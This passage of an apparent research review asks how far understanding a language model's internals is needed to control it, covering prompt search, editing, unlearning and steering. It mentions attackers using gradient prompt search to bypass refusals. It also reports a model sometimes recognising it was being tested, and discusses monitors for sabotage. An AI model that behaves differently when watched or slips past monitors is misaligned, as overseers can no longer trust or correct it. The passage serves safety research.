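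The experiments used 5,000 passages from Wikipedia articles and three models that are now old. They searched automatically for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a target token the model's first choice to come next. When the target was the token that really came next in the article, the search succeeded in over 97% of cases. On smaller sets of passages, it succeeded at least 85% of the time for the 75 tokens that a model rated most likely. When targets were drawn evenly from a model's whole ranking, the success rate was 46% for Falcon-7b. A few of the least likely tokens became the first choice after a prompt of four tokens or fewer. These success rates are minimums, since the search may have missed prompts that work.

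The search used the model's weights to calculate which changes to a prompt would help, but nobody had to interpret the weights, so it gave a lot of control with little understanding. Attackers have used the same method to make models produce content that their developers had trained them to refuse. A developer therefore can't assume that no prompt will produce a harmful output just because the model assigns that output a very low probability.

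Bhargava and colleagues also prove that a single attention layer cannot reach some outputs. The fixed text pushes the layer's output in some direction, and the prompt has to cancel the part of this push that points away from the target. The layer's weights limit how much each prompt token can cancel. If the unwanted part has size 6 and each token can cancel at most 0.5, the prompt needs at least 12 tokens. Knowing the layer's internals therefore gives a guarantee that no amount of prompting could. Whether the result extends to whole models is still unknown.

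Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, estimate what ordinary requests can achieve, with statistical guarantees and no access to the model's internals:

1. The tester chooses a set of opening conversations, a range of requests and something to measure, such as how formal the text is. She divides the measure into N intervals.
2. From one opening, she samples m requests and records which intervals the results fall into. These form the reachable set for that opening.
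3. She repeats this for k openings and keeps the intervals that she reached from all of them. These form the estimated controllable set.

If a request lands in an interval with probability at least p, then m requests all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. The chance of missing any such interval is at most N times this. To keep that chance below δ, she needs

m ≥ log(δ/N) / log(1 − p),

and at least N requests. With 100 intervals and both p and δ at 5%, 149 requests are enough. With 8 intervals and a p of 0.1%, she needs 5,073. Cheng and colleagues give 2,204 for this second case, apparently because they mixed base-10 and natural logarithms. With so few requests, the chance of missing an interval could be as high as 88%.

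The number of openings needed depends on the share of openings from which an output must be reachable. If that share is 90%, and the permitted error and the chance of exceeding it are both 5%, the formula gives 57. The proof assumes that each estimated reachable set contains only results with a probability of at least p. But sampling also picks up rarer results, so the estimated controllable set can be too large.

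In the main experiment, three small models had to write text with a requested formality between 0 and 1, and received feedback after each attempt. Without examples to imitate, none of them covered the whole range within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B did, but SmolLM3-3B didn't. Control also varied greatly between tasks. Gemma was almost perfect at producing an even or odd number on request, while the best image generator tested was typically off by about 3.5 objects when asked for up to 20.

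A model can be able to produce every level of formality and still not produce the one a user asks for. In a single turn without examples, a larger Qwen model with 14 billion parameters missed the requested value by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random values. So the user also needs to know which requests lead to which results. This knowledge is a kind of explanation, though it doesn't include the model's internals.

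The guarantees hold only for the chosen openings, requests and measure, and the method doesn't explain why SmolLM3-3B failed. It also counts an output as unreachable if ordinary requests almost never produce it, even if one of Bhargava's strange prompts would. The method can therefore show that a model is usable, but not that it is safe from attackers.

### Finding a fact and changing it

Changing a model permanently seems to require more understanding, because somebody has to decide which weights to alter. Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, and 652 facts that it knew. They located each fact by causal tracing:

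1. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", to which it answered "Seattle" with a probability of 92%.
2. They added noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", and the probability fell to 0.1%.
3. They restored the original activity in a few neighbouring layers and measured how much of the probability returned. The layers that restored the most presumably carry the fact.

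They then used an editing method called ROME, which alters the weights of one layer, to make the model give a false answer. If understanding the model helped to control it, edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing had located the fact. At layer 6, the usual place for such edits, the correlation between the tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results explained only 0.1 percentage points more.

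Part of the reason may be that the task was too easy. ROME scored above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there were few failures for tracing to predict, and most of the 94.7% probably comes from that last layer. When Hase and colleagues changed the editing task to resemble tracing more closely, the tracing results predicted success to some extent, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

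*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) reports clear benefits from a different kind of localisation, which identifies the parts of a model that look up a fact. It also uses a stricter measure of success. Editing the lookup blocks the fact whatever the format of the question. An edit elsewhere may change the answer to one form of question but leave the fact accessible through others, and further training can undo the change.

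The two results are compatible, because Hase and colleagues mainly measured whether the model gave the new answer to the original prompt. A developer who wants to correct an outdated fact gains little from knowing where the model stores it. But location seems to matter if she wants to remove knowledge of how to make a weapon, because the edit then has to survive attempts to recover that knowledge. Researchers have continued to develop localisation for purposes like this. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) describes methods for locating the neurons responsible for leaking private data, and the weights or circuits to change when a model has to forget something.

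### Detecting a concept and steering with it

Developers can also steer a model by changing its internal activity while it writes, usually by adding a fixed direction that represents a concept. Sparse autoencoders seemed to offer many such directions, already labelled. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on 500 concepts and two small Gemma 2 models. Each method had to detect whether a text contained a concept and make a model work the concept into its answers to unrelated instructions.

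For detection, guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. For steering, an AI judge gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns to detect and steer together) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
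| Difference in average activity with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, existing labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe (a simple classifier of internal activity) | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The direction that reveals a concept can differ from the direction in which a push produces it. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but one of the worst tools for steering. Choosing autoencoder features with the help of labelled examples greatly improved detection but slightly reduced the steering score. The two directions also differed in the linear system above, where the output vector was (1, 0) and the input vector was (1, 1).

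Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that poor labels were partly responsible for the autoencoders' low scores. A language model had written the labels in *AxBench*, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the tags that people had put on their posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, and kept up to 50 of the best matches from each forum. With these labels, autoencoders steered nearly as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that scored 0.615 in *AxBench*, but less well than prompting. Leaving out the step that checks whether a feature influences the model's output hardly changed the results. So features that are active when a topic comes up often steer the model towards that topic, and a correct label is more useful for control than the earlier results suggested.

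The comparison favors autoencoders, however. Wu and colleagues gave every method the same 500 concepts, while Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which they had found good features. Prompting also did better with the new labels, so these concepts were probably easier than the ones in *AxBench*, which is where the LoRA score comes from. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with features a form of "controlled" damage to the model, and they expect it to be more useful for checking what a feature represents than for controlling products.

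Prompting also had an advantage in both studies because the models were trying to follow instructions. A prompt is much less dependable if a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did.

### Matching the explanation to the kind of control

To stop a system, an overseer needs a working switch and a warning that something is wrong, but she doesn't need to know how the system works. The warning can come from a detector that is useless for steering the system, such as a linear probe that recognises signs of sabotage.

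A record of which requests lead to which results is usually enough for explicit control of everyday outputs. Methods like *GenCtrl* can produce this record without explaining the model's internals. But it covers only tested conditions, so a user in an unfamiliar situation would benefit from knowing why the model responds as it does.

If something harmful can build up without affecting the output, the overseer needs a way to measure it. This may not require a full explanation, or even an extra measurement. In the linear example, showing the operator x₁ + x₂ instead of x₁ is enough, because she can then work out both numbers from two successive outputs. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a reading of its internal activity, or just a reliable log of the files it opens.

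Permanently removing knowledge or a habit from a model is the kind of control that most plausibly depends on understanding the mechanism. The evidence for this is still limited, and it comes from removing facts that researchers selected, not dangerous skills that a model uses in many different ways.

Under aligned and delegated control, the machine has to do more of the understanding. A car that guesses its passenger needs a toilet must have a model of the passenger. The passenger doesn't need a model of the car, only some reason to trust it. Yampolskiy quotes Worley's analysis of alignment, in which an AI must learn a person's values and the person must know enough about the AI to believe that it shares them. The second requirement calls for explanation, and it is hardest to meet when the system can mislead people about itself.

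Researchers could measure how much an explanation helps with control by asking several teams to remove the same planted behavior from copies of a model. Every team could prompt and retrain its copy, but only half would receive an explanation of the mechanism behind the behavior. Other researchers would then try to bring the behavior back with new prompts and a little further training. If it returned less often in the copies edited with the explanation, this kind of control would depend at least partly on understanding. If it returned equally often in both groups, developers would have less reason to wait for better explanations before trying to remove dangerous behaviors.
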